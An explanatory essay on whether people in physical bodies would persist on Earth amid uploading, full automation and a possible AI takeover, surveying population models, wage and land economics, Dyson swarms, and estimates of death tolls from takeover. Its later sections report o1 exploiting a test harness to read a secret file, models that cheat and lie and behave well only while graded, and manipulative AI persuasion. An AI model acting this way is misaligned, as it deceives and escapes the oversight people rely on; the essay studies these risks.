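| 0 | 7.99 billion | 8 million | 8.0 billion |
| 2 | 4.6 billion | 52 million | 4.7 billion |
| 4 | 2.7 billion | 340 million | 3.0 billion |
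| 6 | 1.5 billion | 2.2 billion | 3.7 billion |
| 8 | 0.9 billion | 14 billion | 15 billion |

The embodied population would be down by more than 60 percent in the fourth generation, about 120 years in, but it would be growing again two generations later, even though the earlier decline might reasonably have suggested that it would vanish. By then, most of its members would descend from a group that had once made up one in a thousand people.

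This growth can't continue, because the large-family community would reach a quadrillion people by generation 20. Families might get smaller, as they did among the Hutterites, another religious community in North America, who averaged about ten children per family in the middle of the twentieth century and have had far fewer since. If a government instead limited couples to two children, the rule would slowly end any community that lost members, even though it sounds neutral. A community that keeps 85 percent of its children needs about 2.35 children per couple to keep its numbers steady.

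It also matters when people leave. Someone who raises four children and uploads on her deathbed doesn't make the next generation on Earth any smaller. Only people who upload before having children, or who take their children with them, count as leaving in this model.

Moving away from Earth has the same effect on the numbers as uploading young. Plenty of people who would never upload might accept a comfortable house in a space habitat with a forest outside and no crowds. Others care about Earth in particular. Someone who wants to live in Jerusalem would not accept a perfect copy in orbit. After a few generations of emigration, the people still on Earth would tend to be those who cared most about living there.

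### If people stop ageing

The outlook changes if medicine ends ageing and people stop having children, because even a low rate of permanent uploading would then eventually leave no one in a physical body. Suppose 8 billion people have bodies at the start, and 0.1 percent of those remaining upload each year and never come back. After t years, 8 billion × 0.999^t people remain. Only about 8 in 100 would upload in the first 80 years, but half would have done so after about 690 years. About 360,000 people would still have bodies after 10,000 years, and the last would upload after roughly 23,000 years.

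The result depends heavily on the rate, which nobody knows.

| Share uploading each year | Left after 1,000 years | Left after 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 7.2 billion | 2.9 billion |
| 0.1% | 2.9 billion | 360,000 |
| 1% | 350,000 | Nobody |

Longer lives could help preserve embodiment, because people who object to uploading today would still be alive to object. Past cultures changed partly because their members died and their children thought differently. But longer lives also give people more time to change their minds. A person with a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing her mind in any year is almost certain to do so at least once within 10,000 years, and once is enough if uploading is irreversible.

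The model treats everyone as equally likely to upload, which is surely wrong. The keenest people would upload early and those left would be harder to tempt, so the annual rate would fall. If just 1 percent of people would never upload, 80 million would remain indefinitely, nearly as many as live in Germany. But over a life of 10,000 years, even a small annual chance of uploading adds up. A person would be more likely than not to keep her body that long only if her chance of giving it up averaged less than about 1 in 14,000 a year.

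The other unrealistic assumption is that nobody has children, and dropping it changes the outcome. To replace the people lost to uploading at 0.1 percent a year, each couple would need one child every 500 years. If accidents killed people at the death rate of today's 20-year-olds, they would remove about as many people as uploading does. Each couple would then need one child every 250 years to make up for both, a rate that people who like children could easily meet.

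### Which facts decide the outcome

A real population would probably include both people who turned down life extension, as most of Pew's respondents said they would, and people who accepted it. The first group would live and die as in the generational model, while the second would face centuries of temptation to leave. In either case, embodied life lasts if births at least make up for departures and deaths. Fertility therefore matters most. Over ordinary lifespans, a community that averages fewer than two children per couple shrinks even if everyone stays, while one that averages six can lose almost two thirds of its children to departure and still hold steady.

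The number of people with bodies also depends on whether uploads can return to physical life. Suppose that each year in the ageless population, 0.1 percent of people with bodies upload and 0.01 percent of uploads return. The embodied share would settle at about 9 percent, or 730 million out of 8 billion. A return rate one-tenth of the upload rate is therefore enough to maintain a large permanent population instead of one near extinction. Returning could be easy for someone whose body had been kept alive and unharmed. After a destructive scan, it would require growing a new body and writing a mind into its living brain, which looks harder than reading a mind out.

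Of these numbers, AI could change retention most quickly. An AI far better than any human at persuasion could find the argument that works on a particular Amish teenager, or speak to her in the voice of an uploaded grandmother who misses her. If this cut retention from 85 percent to 30 percent, even a community with six children per couple would shrink by a tenth each generation. In the ageless population, persuasion that raised the uploading rate from 0.1 to 1 percent a year would empty Earth in about 2,300 years. People might also face pressure to upload without any persuasion, for example if employers hired only uploads or hospitals stopped treating bodies.

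The character of the early uploads might matter too. *The dark path to eternal life* (Laakasuo et al., 2021) found that people who scored high on Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends, were more likely to approve of uploading. If people who approve of uploading are also more willing to do it, the first uploads would include more than their share of manipulative people and would have the most time to make copies and gain influence.

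AI could also protect the choice, for instance by screening out manipulation or enforcing a waiting period before any irreversible scan. Ten years would be a small part of an ageless person's life, and a wait that long would prevent most decisions made on a passing mood. Protecting children's choice is harder, because a community can keep more of its members by keeping its young people ignorant of the alternatives. Some religious communities already limit schooling partly for this reason. If an outside government insisted on informing every 18-year-old about uploading, it would defend their freedom to choose but might also bring the community to an end.

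## Could embodied humans afford to stay on Earth?

Anyone who keeps a body has to pay for its food, water and space. If machines did all the work, embodied humans could still afford to live on Earth as long as they owned or received even a small share of what the machines produced. The danger would be greatest after industry ran short of land on Earth and before it moved most of its growth into space. People who owned nothing and had no government to support them would be in danger from the start.

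### What would happen to wages

In a competitive market, a worker earns roughly what one more worker adds to output. In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), Matthew Barnett argues that AI able to do every job would act like an enormous increase in the number of workers. He writes output as

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c,

where A is the level of technology, L is labour (people and AI together), K is machinery and buildings, W is land, and the exponents add up to 1. The wage is then a × Y/L.

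Suppose the exponents are 0.6 for labour, 0.35 for capital and 0.05 for land, which are close to their present shares of income. If AI multiplied the labour force by 1,000 before more factories were built, the wage would fall by 94 percent. If the number of factories also grew 1,000-fold, the wage would fall by only 29 percent, and better technology could easily make up for that. But if the exponent for land were 0.3, the same growth in labour and factories would cut the wage by 87 percent.

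Barnett thinks wages may well hold up or rise for years after such AI arrives. He is pessimistic about the long run because technology can't improve forever. Even if productivity grew only 1 percent a year, it would multiply by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. He guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance that wages will fall below subsistence level within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100.

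In an economy of humans alone, wages would recover from a fall that deep because starvation would make workers scarce. They wouldn't recover if machines could do the same work for less than it costs to feed a person. The theory of comparative advantage, which explains why a worse producer can still gain from trade, implies that people could always find something useful to do, but not that the pay would buy enough food.

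None of this has happened yet. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that further automation would currently raise average wages, although the share of American income that goes to workers fell from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019. But the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. If that continued, work that AI does for $100,000 today would cost about $46 in three years.

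Some customers may insist on a human nurse, priest or footballer. In the interview *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell discuss such "relational" work as something that could stay scarce. But people who earn money only from each other can't, as a group, buy food and land from anyone else. To do that, they would need the owners of the machines to want human services too.

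### The land that feeds one person

Farmers use about 2,000 square metres of cropland per person, averaged over the world. Averaged over day, night and the seasons, each square metre receives about 200 watts of sunlight, and a typical solar panel turns 20 percent of it into electricity. The land that feeds one person could therefore supply

2,000 × 200 × 0.2 = 80,000 watts,

or 80 kilowatts for computing. An adult's food provides only about 100 watts, so panels would get 800 times as much usable energy from the same field.

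With 2025 hardware, a body still needs less land than an upload. One upload would require at least 4,000 AI chips, each drawing about a kilowatt, and powering them would take as much land as growing food for at least 50 people. But if computers became as efficient as the brain, which runs on about 20 watts, the land that feeds one person could power 4,000 uploads.

Land is cheap today. Pasture in Montana costs around $920 an acre (Trammell and Patel, *Capital in the 22nd Century*, 2025), so 2,000 square metres would cost about $450. Builders would use empty land before they bid for farms. Solar panels covering the Sahara would supply about 18 times as much energy as the world uses now. Energy use would outgrow that supply in nearly 150 years if it grew 2 percent a year, but in just over four years if it doubled every year.

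People could also live on less land. If factories turned electricity into food at 5 percent efficiency, feeding one person would take 2 kilowatts, which 50 square metres of solar panels could supply. That would cut the land needed to feed a person by a factor of 40, though they would still need somewhere to live.

Energy from space would make the cost of sustaining a human body trivial. Earth receives less than one two-billionth of the Sun's light. If a Dyson swarm captured the rest and embodied humans owned a billionth of the swarm, they would have about twice as much energy as all the sunlight that reaches Earth. Industry might want Earth's rock for longer than its sunlight, because Earth has about half the mass of the four inner planets. But a civilisation that could take Earth apart could also mine Mercury, Venus and the asteroids, so it could obtain a great deal of rock before it needed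 to evict anyone.

### Retiring on the work of emulations

Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy in which embodied humans no longer work and whole brain emulations, which he calls "ems", do the work instead. Because copying workers is cheap, the number of ems grows until each earns only enough to pay for its computer, power and cooling. In *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?*, Hanson expects most ems to be copies of a few hundred exceptionally productive people. Ems would typically think a thousand times faster than humans and live in a few dense cities, leaving most of the planet to embodied humans.

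Humans could not compete for any job, but they would start out owning all the capital. Hanson assumes that the economy doubles every month, so $1,000 that kept pace with it would become about $4 million in a year. But many people own little besides their ability to work, and he warns that they may starve unless they acquire assets, insurance or a claim on somebody else's wealth.

Hanson explains why ems would let idle humans keep their property by comparing humans to today's retirees, whom workers don't kill for their savings. He thinks affection is only part of the reason. Seizing humans' wealth would damage the laws and markets that everyone relies on, and other groups would fear losing their own, especially ems who had retired on their savings. Many ems would also have human friends and relatives.

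The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), objected that ems live through thousands of years in one human year. If each generation of ems had a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property, the chance of a seizure within one human year, or about 100 em generations, would be around 40 percent. At the same pace, humans would have at least an even chance of keeping their property for 10,000 human years only if the risk per generation were below about 1 in 1.4 million. Caplan himself, however, expects owners to copy only docile workers, who would be no threat.

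Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that he had offered "a reasonable hope", not a guarantee. He expects the age of em to last only a year or two of human time, and says he can tell us little about what follows. So his argument is much less useful for the far future than it first appears.

A reader commenting on Hanson's post *Retiring Humans* pointed out that robots would have an obvious way to tell their own group from humans. If every em trusted that only people with bodies would have their property seized, retired ems would have little reason to fear being next.

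Hanson expected emulation to arrive before human-level AI, but the order now looks reversed. AI workers would have no human relatives and might never need to retire, which removes two of his reasons. Damage to laws and markets would remain a reason for as long as AI systems shared them with humans.

Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2016) describes a hypothetical battery company that replaces its workers, inventor and chief executive with machines, then borrows from automated banks and sells to automated mines. Each change makes the company more efficient, and eventually no human is involved as a worker, investor or customer. An economy of such firms could keep growing even after the last person had died.

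### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people to function. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers, officials and a public that mostly obeys the law without force. A ruler who starves the population loses revenue and may lose the army. If AI does the work and the policing, and taxes come from company profits, a ruler who mistreats people has much less to lose.

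Humans could lose the means to live on Earth even if no AI system rebels. A company that keeps humans in charge of its decisions may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country may fear falling behind its rivals. Firms that profit from automation can use their profits to lobby against limits on it. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI-run industry could eventually outbid humans for land, energy and raw materials, or stop maintaining the supply chains that human bodies depend on.

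A close real example of a government that hardly needs its citizens' work is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and depends less on taxing its citizens. *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) uses one such state, Qatar, as an encouraging example. Migrants make up about 94 percent of its workforce, while citizens receive pensions of at least $5,700 a month and can retire at 50. Qatar shows that such a government can be very generous, but its citizens have little power to make sure the payments continue.

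Barnett and colleagues also point out that rich countries now spend 15 to 35 percent of GDP on pensions, health care and other social programmes, compared with less than 10 percent a century ago. Much of that money goes to people who don't work, so economic usefulness can't be the only reason governments support people. But pensioners vote, and most of them have children with jobs, whereas there is no precedent for how a government treats its people when none of them are needed for anything.

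Trammell and Patel suggest that people without economic power could keep political power through their ability to do damage, since new technology may put dangerous weapons within reach of many more people. Kulveit, in a comment on their essay, replied that engineered diseases threaten people far more than they threaten a government that runs on machines. If the threat worked, he added, the government would have a reason to keep fewer people, perhaps as brains in vats rather than in bodies, because they would be easier to guard.

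*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment, which it says all assume that technology advances without interruption while humans lose power. Interruptions could give governments time to write better rules. But a delay of a few decades would change little over thousands of years unless people used it well.

### Who would own the machines

Capital has so far depended on labour. A carpenter with ten hammers works hardly any faster than one with two, so as the rich accumulate more equipment, each piece earns them less and workers become more valuable. This limits inequality. Trammell and Patel argue that full automation would remove that limit, because robots could use the extra hammers. Nearly all income would then go to the robots' owners.

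Ownership is already very unequal. The richest 1 percent of American households own 54 percent of publicly traded shares, the poorer half own 1 percent, and about 42 percent of Americans have no shares at all. Poorer families hold much of their wealth in houses, which contribute nothing to making robots. People who save more or get better returns would then pull further and further ahead, and a family that spent its fortune could never earn it back.

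Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up, which is to combine imported machinery with their own underused labour. Natural resources would make up for little of this loss, since they bring in only about 5 percent of world income and foreigners own many of them. Even within one country, the gains may not reach most households. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) assumes in its main model that domestic households, as owners, receive only 45 percent of the net profits from automation.

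Barnett and colleagues, whose company Mechanize is trying to automate all work, are more optimistic. They calculate that if American output and tax revenue rose tenfold, the government could pay everyone aged 18 or over more than $150,000 a year. They concede that people with almost no capital might starve, but think the risk is small for citizens of rich democracies, who are a minority of the world's population.

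Kulveit disputes the assumption that humans would keep owning the capital. His comment cites *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, which argues that rapid change creates new kinds of capital faster than ordinary investors can buy into them, and that AI systems would know far more about which ones to buy. He expects the human share to fall to roughly zero. How close to zero it falls matters greatly for embodied life. A billionth of a Dyson swarm would be plenty, but a billionth of an economy still confined to Earth would amount to about enough land to feed ten people.

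### Relative poverty and the price of land

Suppose the economy grows 5 percent a year, while a family spends most of its income, so its wealth grows only 2 percent a year. After 200 years the family is more than 50 times as rich, but its share of the world's wealth has fallen by 99.7 percent. If it wants medicine, clothes and furniture, which machines make ever more cheaply, it lives extremely well.

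Land is different because nobody can make much more of it. If landowners keep receiving a constant share of world income, rents rise as fast as the economy, and the family could then rent only 0.3 percent as much land as its ancestors could. Being poorer than others harms people physically only if they need something whose price rises with other people's wealth. A family that owned its field, or lived on factory-made food in a small flat, could ignore most of the rise in rents.

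Large families face the same problem sooner. The communities most likely to keep embodied life going are those with many children, but if a couple divides its wealth among six children, each child gets a third of what each parent had. For each generation to be as rich as the last, the family's wealth would have to grow about 3.7 percent a year after spending. Trammell and Patel conclude that people with high birth rates will inherit the Earth only if governments cap inequality.

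### Protections that could last for centuries

| Protection | What it needs in order to last | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in automated firms | Courts that respect small owners, and heirs who don't sell | New firms make old shares worthless, or one generation spends everything |
| Land that nobody can sell | Exemption from land taxes, and secure water, air and climate | A later government repeals the rule |
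| Transfers from the state | A government that wants to keep paying | People have no leverage when payments stop |
| Limits on copying minds | Enforcement wherever there are computers | A single defector makes billions of copies |

It would be easy to give people shares before full automation, but they would struggle to keep them afterwards. A trust that paid its beneficiaries an income and never let them sell would prevent the worst mistakes. It would still need managers who could keep up with the rest of the market and wouldn't cheat the beneficiaries.

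Transfers could provide an income to people who own nothing. In *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, Bond and Kremens (2023) favour a tax-funded basic income if all income ends up with the owners of capital. This could be affordable, since paying 10 billion people $20,000 a year would take less than 2 percent of a world economy a hundred times the size of today's. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them as taxpayers. Trammell and Patel want governments to tax capital jointly, because owners could otherwise move it to countries with lower taxes, or eventually into space.

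One advantage of land rights is that a field feeds the same number of people however rich everyone else becomes. Giving 10 billion people 2,000 square metres each would take about 13 percent of Earth's land. Rules against selling land can work for generations, as they did when European landowners used the fee tail to stop their heirs from selling the family estate. But most Western countries abolished fee tails one to two centuries ago, so such rules can also be repealed.

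A tax on the market value of land could undo these rights without repealing them. Economists like land taxes because landowners can't respond by producing less land or moving it abroad. But if machines would pay a fortune for a farmer's field, a tax on its full value would force the farmer to leave. Sharing the revenue equally among all people would solve this as long as most of them had bodies. If a trillion uploads also received equal shares, each person's share would cover the tax on about 150 square metres, less than a tenth of the land it takes to feed a person today.

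Limits on copying would protect those shares, but a complete ban would need to hold everywhere and forever. A weaker rule could require anyone who makes a copy to support it out of their own share, so that copying wouldn't reduce anyone else's. Someone could still make a few copies in secret, but these would do little harm if they couldn't claim land or income.

Inalienable land, with transfers for people who own no land, looks like the best of these protections for embodied life. It would be most valuable in the years or decades before industry moves into space, when others would be most tempted to buy or seize land. Every protection needs courts and police to enforce it. If AI systems ran the courts and police, people would keep their land only as long as those systems had some reason to uphold the law.

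## If AI systems held power, would they leave embodied humans alive on Earth?

AI systems that had seized power could keep every living person alive with less than a billionth of the resources within their reach. Their choice would depend mainly on whether they cared about people even slightly, or expected somebody else to reward them for sparing people. Nobody knows how likely that is. Even if they did keep people alive, the ways of doing so that use the fewest resources wouldn't leave people in their bodies on a living planet.

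The same question arises whether people lost power slowly, through the economy, or all at once.

### What Earth's sunlight is worth

Sunlight spreads out over a sphere whose radius is the distance from the Sun to Earth, d = 1.5 × 10^11 metres. Earth has a radius R of 6.4 × 10^6 metres, so it intercepts a disc of area πR². Its share of the Sun's light is

πR² ÷ 4πd² = R² ÷ 4d² = 4.5 × 10^−10,

or about 1 part in 2.2 billion.

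*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) sketches how machines could capture nearly all the rest of the Sun's energy with a Dyson swarm made from Mercury. The process starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury, which power machines that mine the planet and launch the material into space to make solar collectors. The collectors beam energy back, which speeds up the mining. The calculation assumes that a third of the captured sunlight reaches Mercury as useful energy, that a tenth of this energy goes into lifting material off the planet, that half the material is good enough for collectors, and that the collectors take five years to build and position. On these assumptions, Mercury would be gone in 31 years, and most of its mass would leave in the last four.

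Building the swarm would probably take longer than 31 years, because the calculation leaves out waste heat. Overcoming Mercury's gravity takes 1.8 × 10^30 joules, and the total is ten times that if only a tenth of the energy goes into lifting material. If half of that total became heat on the planet over four years, Mercury's surface would have to reach about 11,000 degrees Celsius to radiate it away, twice the temperature of the Sun's surface. Machines could waste less energy or process the material in space, but 31 years still looks optimistic. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) points out that almost nobody has tried to estimate how long advanced AI would need for projects like this. The delay hardly matters for the far future, since a swarm that took 3,000 years to build would darken Earth just as completely.

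A full swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun would stop all direct sunlight from reaching Earth. Daylight would look almost normal until the last few years of construction. Then plants and plankton would stop growing, and nearly all natural food chains would collapse. The swarm would have to release the energy it captured, and whether Earth froze would depend on where that energy went. If the swarm radiated it evenly in all directions as infrared, Earth would receive about as much energy as today, but in a form that plants can't use. If it sent much of the energy elsewhere, the land would freeze within months and the oceans over centuries.

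To keep Earth lit, the swarm would need a gap much wider than Earth, because the Sun is much wider than Earth. For people to see the whole Sun, a gap at Mercury's distance must be about 860,000 kilometres across, more than twice the distance from Earth to the Moon. That is 1 part in 73,000 of the swarm's area. The gap must also follow Earth, while the collectors go around the Sun about four times a year, so each collector would have to turn edge-on or move aside as it passed the gap. Leaving a belt open all the way around would be simpler, but the belt would take up 0.7 percent of the area. With either design, collectors further out could catch most of the light that came through and missed Earth, which would reduce the loss towards the 1 part in 2.2 billion that reaches Earth.

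### What a year of delay costs

Leaving Earth its sunlight would barely slow an AI that wanted to settle the universe. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that a complete Dyson swarm could launch small self-copying probes to every galaxy within their range in at most about six hours. Leaving a moving gap in the swarm so that sunlight still reached Earth would lengthen the launch by about 0.3 seconds.

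A late start would cost far more, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach. Ord gives the affectable universe a radius of 16.5 billion light years, on a scale that factors out the expansion, and this radius shrinks by about one light year per year. Volume goes with the cube of the radius, so the share lost each year is

3 ÷ 16.5 billion = 1.8 × 10^−10,

or 1 part in 5.5 billion. Ord puts the loss at about three galaxies a year. Beren (2026), in *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe*, gives a similar estimate, on the order of one.

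A commenter in a forum debate about using up the Sun estimated that a two-year delay would lose 0.00000004 percent of the universe, or 200 galaxies. The percentage is about right, but that share of the 20 billion galaxies within reach is 8. At Ord's rate, a two-year delay would lose six or seven.

Three galaxies contain hundreds of billions of stars, while the sunlight reaching Earth is less than a billionth of the Sun's output. Nearly all of what an AI with ambitions on this scale would lose by sparing Earth would come from any delay at the start, and even that loss would be a tiny fraction of the total. Ord notes that a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it improved the chance of success by 1 part in 5 billion.

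These figures depend on the AI being patient. One that cared mostly about the next century, or about resources close to home, would give up much more by leaving Earth alone. The figures also depend on the expansion of the universe continuing to accelerate, as the standard cosmological model predicts. If that prediction is wrong, the AI could lose much less by waiting.

### Why an indifferent AI wouldn't pay

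Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, argues that the abundance of resources elsewhere in the Solar System would not by itself keep people safe. He compares Earth's share of the sunlight to $77 out of the $170 billion that the businessman Bernard Arnault then owned. Arnault can easily afford to send a stranger $77, but that gives him no reason to do it. Even if he spent his whole fortune on random things at $77 each, he could pay for only about 2.2 billion of them, and there are far more possible things than that.

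People probably couldn't buy the sunlight either, because AI systems could use it to make more than people could offer in return.

The argument assumes that at least one superintelligence would want all the sunlight, and Yudkowsky expects commercial pressure to produce one. He argues that training AI to solve increasingly hard problems rewards persistence, and that a company that built an easygoing AI would replace it with a more profitable one. His example is a security test in which OpenAI's model o1 had to break into a computer, but the computer had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the system running the test, started a new copy of the target with an instruction to print the secret file, and read the answer. This is good evidence of persistence at a task, but that is very different from wanting all of a star's light. Yudkowsky's stronger, more general argument is that even an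 AI with a hundred different goals would have a reason to take all the energy it could if more energy always helped with just one of them.

Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Yudkowsky, has argued that an indifferent AI would have several reasons to destroy life on Earth. It could use both the Sun and the biosphere for energy. He roughly recalls that burning a square metre of living matter yields about ten times as much energy as a day of sunlight on the same area. He also argues that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, and that killing them might be easier than guarding against that. Being useful wouldn't keep people safe for long, he says, because a capable enough AI could turn the same atoms into a better trading partner. Horse numbers fell steeply after the car arrived, and many of the remaining horses are kept because people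 like them.

The energy in the biosphere is the weakest of these reasons. By Soares's figure, it equals about ten days of the sunlight that reaches Earth. The Sun puts out that much in less than a thousandth of a second, so the biosphere's energy could matter only before the swarm was built. The threat of a rival would also fade once AI systems controlled everything needed to build one. But even if an indifferent AI didn't kill people deliberately, it would probably kill them by accident, by blocking the Sun or filling the planet with waste heat. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the size of the universe would not prevent this. The serious disagreement is about whether the AI would be indifferent.

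### How a slight motive could save people

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agrees that people would die if AI systems had no motive to keep them alive, but he argued in September 2025 that the systems would probably have one. They might care about people a little, perhaps because they learned from human writing. They might also expect a reward, since an AI spreading through space could one day meet aliens who cared what had happened to humanity. An AI could also take part in acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each do something the other wants because each predicts that the other will do the same.

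Greenblatt thinks the main drawback for an AI of keeping people alive would be the delay at the start. After a few decades, it could give humanity an entire star and lose almost nothing. This is why he ranks the options as he does.

| What survives | What the AI has to do first | Likely delay | Galaxies lost, out of 20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploads only | Scan people before industry kills them | About two days | 0.02 |
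| People in shelters | Build shelters and move everyone in | Under a month | Under 0.3 |
| An intact Earth | Do most of its early building somewhere else | Under a year | Under 4 |

He gave the delays for shelters and an intact Earth himself. The two-day figure for uploads follows from his guess that they might use a trillionth of all resources. In a later exchange, he said the gap between uploads and living bodies might be small, since scanning everyone would also take time.

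Shelters would need very little power. Yudkowsky estimates that 8 billion human bodies need 800 gigawatts. Making their food in factories, at 2 kilowatts per person, would raise that to 16,000 gigawatts, or about one 24-trillionth of the Sun's output. People in the shelters would still live in physical bodies on Earth, though the oceans outside might have boiled away.

Under this ranking, an AI that cared about humans just enough to choose the option needing the fewest resources would scan people and let their bodies die. Only the option needing the most resources preserves Earth as people know it, although even that would take less than a billionth of the total.

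### Adding up the deaths

Greenblatt first estimates the risk that industrial growth would kill people. He gives an 85 percent chance that AI systems would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and a 20 percent chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough, for example because they were in too much of a hurry. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives a 68 percent chance that the motive exists and is enough. He raises this to about 75 percent because the AI systems might care a great deal or might not want to grow fast. That leaves a 25 percent chance that industrial growth kills a large share of humanity, including a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone.

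He then adds two other causes.

| Cause | Chance that it kills everyone |
|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 15% |
| AI systems that actively want people dead or drastically altered | 4% |
| The takeover itself | 5%, if industrial growth hasn't already done so |

If the three risks were independent, humanity would escape all of them with a probability of 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, or 78 percent, leaving a 22 percent chance of extinction. Greenblatt puts that chance at about 25 percent. In the other 75 percent of cases, he expects an average of 35 percent of people to die, which adds 26 percentage points. He therefore estimates that an AI takeover would kill about half of all people (51 percent). This is an average over outcomes that range from hardly any deaths to no survivors.

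He describes these as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, and the result is sensitive to his guesses. More than half of his estimated chance that AI systems would have a motive to keep humans alive comes from trade. That is the hardest part to believe, since it requires distant beings who care about humans and an AI that responds to their offers. He puts the chance that AI systems would be kind enough on their own at roughly 50 percent. Without trade, the 68 percent would fall to 40.

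He doesn't count being uploaded as death if the person agreed to it or would accept it on reflection, and he defines extinction as everyone dying within 300 years. So his 75 percent chance that humanity survives is an upper limit on his estimate for embodied humans, and it covers only the first 300 years.

### Would a little concern be enough?

An AI that slightly prefers to keep humans alive may not make even a slight sacrifice to do so. Somebody who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents spends her whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than 1 percent of it on apples. Similarly, an AI might prefer a universe with people to an otherwise identical one without them, but prefer an extra galaxy to the people. If keeping Earth intact means giving up three galaxies, the AI will do it only if it values Earth more than those three galaxies, even if it owns billions.

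Greenblatt replied that he means a different kind of concern, like that of people who give a fixed share of their income to charity and so give more when they get richer. An AI willing to devote a billionth of its resources to people would keep doing so after learning how much a billionth was. He thinks this sort of concern is fairly natural in a mind that respects the wishes of beings who already exist. He suggests that even people who usually judge actions by their total consequences wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy.

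His critics answered that he was generalising from humans, who evolved in groups where they had to get along. They also argued that an AI carrying out a long plan would have many chances to drop a weak preference in favour of something it wanted more. And an AI that cared slightly about Earth might want to make it beautiful, or to fill it with as much intelligent life as possible, and kill everyone in the process.

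Greenblatt's distinction is sound, but it doesn't show which kind of concern AI would have. Training on human writing makes some respect for existing people plausible, though later training could erode it. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, warns that current methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. Such an AI might treat people well only while someone was grading it.

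An AI that cared about happiness wouldn't necessarily protect people either. *Losing the Future*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, guesses that there is significantly less than a 50 percent chance that a superintelligence would care about consciousness at all. One that did might fill the galaxies with copies of the smallest brain that can feel pleasure, since human bodies would produce less pleasure from the same energy. Embodied humans are safest with an AI that cares about the people who already exist and what they want.

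### Survival without control

Vladimir Nesov's *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025) argues that if AI development continues on its present course, people will probably survive and live well but never control more than a tiny part of the universe.

People often treat animals badly because they benefit from it, for example by getting cheap meat. Nesov argues that an advanced AI would have no use for people, and so no reason to keep them in bad conditions. It also wouldn't have to ration technology. Once it had worked out how to cure a disease, using the cure would take almost no resources, so people could have medicine and comforts as good as physics allows. Only their matter and energy would be limited. No human could grow into a mind that rivalled the strongest AI systems, and in the extremely distant future, when stars have burned out, a civilisation with a small stock of energy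 would have to shrink or end sooner.

The argument depends on what Nesov calls a minimal level of alignment. He compares it to how people would probably feel about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. They might not give the octopuses half the planet, but they wouldn't let them die out if saving them took few resources and was completely safe. Readers objected that humans have a poor record with indigenous peoples and with species they drove to extinction. Those cases usually involved land or labour that somebody wanted, whereas sparing humans would take less than a billionth of the total resources. People do spend more than a billionth of their wealth on protecting endangered species.

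Another reader called this outcome a fragile balance, since an AI that cared slightly less would let people die and one that cared slightly more would share power. But the range between those two seems wide on Greenblatt's figures. Keeping people as uploads might take a trillionth of all resources, while he counts a willingness to use more than a thousandth as a large motive. An AI could therefore be willing to use a billion times the minimum and still keep nearly everything for itself. The balance is fragile only if most AI systems would care either not at all or as much as people do.

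Nesov's baseline is less reassuring about embodied life than it sounds, because he uses "the future of humanity" for everything that develops out of today's civilisation and says that it need not include any biological humans. When a reader asked about an AI that was in a hurry to use Earth, he replied that a stingy one could skip even the uploading. It could let everyone alive today die and recreate humanity later from genetic data and internet archives, which would still count as humanity surviving in his sense.

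Long-term survival would also require continued maintenance. A gap in a Dyson swarm that lets sunlight reach Earth stays open only as long as something steers the collectors around it and clears away the broken ones. If the AI systems' goals never changed, they could maintain the gap for billions of years, more reliably than any human government could. If their goals drifted, people would have no effective way to object. If people had set up the reserve for themselves, someone would at least be able to defend it at first.

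### How likely is a takeover?

All of Greenblatt's percentages assume that a takeover has happened. The overall chance that humanity dies out this way is the chance of a takeover multiplied by the chance of extinction given a takeover.

| Chance of a takeover | Chance of extinction from it | Average share of people killed |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1% | 2% |
| 10% | 2.5% | 5% |
| 15% | 3.8% | 7.5% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 25% |

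If an AI takeover would almost certainly kill everyone, as Yudkowsky and Soares think, then extinction is nearly as likely as takeover. With a 50 percent chance of takeover, the chance of extinction would be close to 50 percent instead of 12.5 percent.

The chance of a takeover is at least as hard to estimate. Paul Christiano helped invent the technique of training AI on human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November he told an audience in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). He said that in such a takeover, even a president who tried to stop the AI systems would be as helpless as one person against the US army.

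Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) adds that in September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 percent within one year and 15 percent within three. In November he said the odds would be roughly even if companies built AI as fast as they could, but he expects them to go more slowly and the risk to be much lower. He has no mathematical model behind these numbers and calls any figure a subjective opinion.

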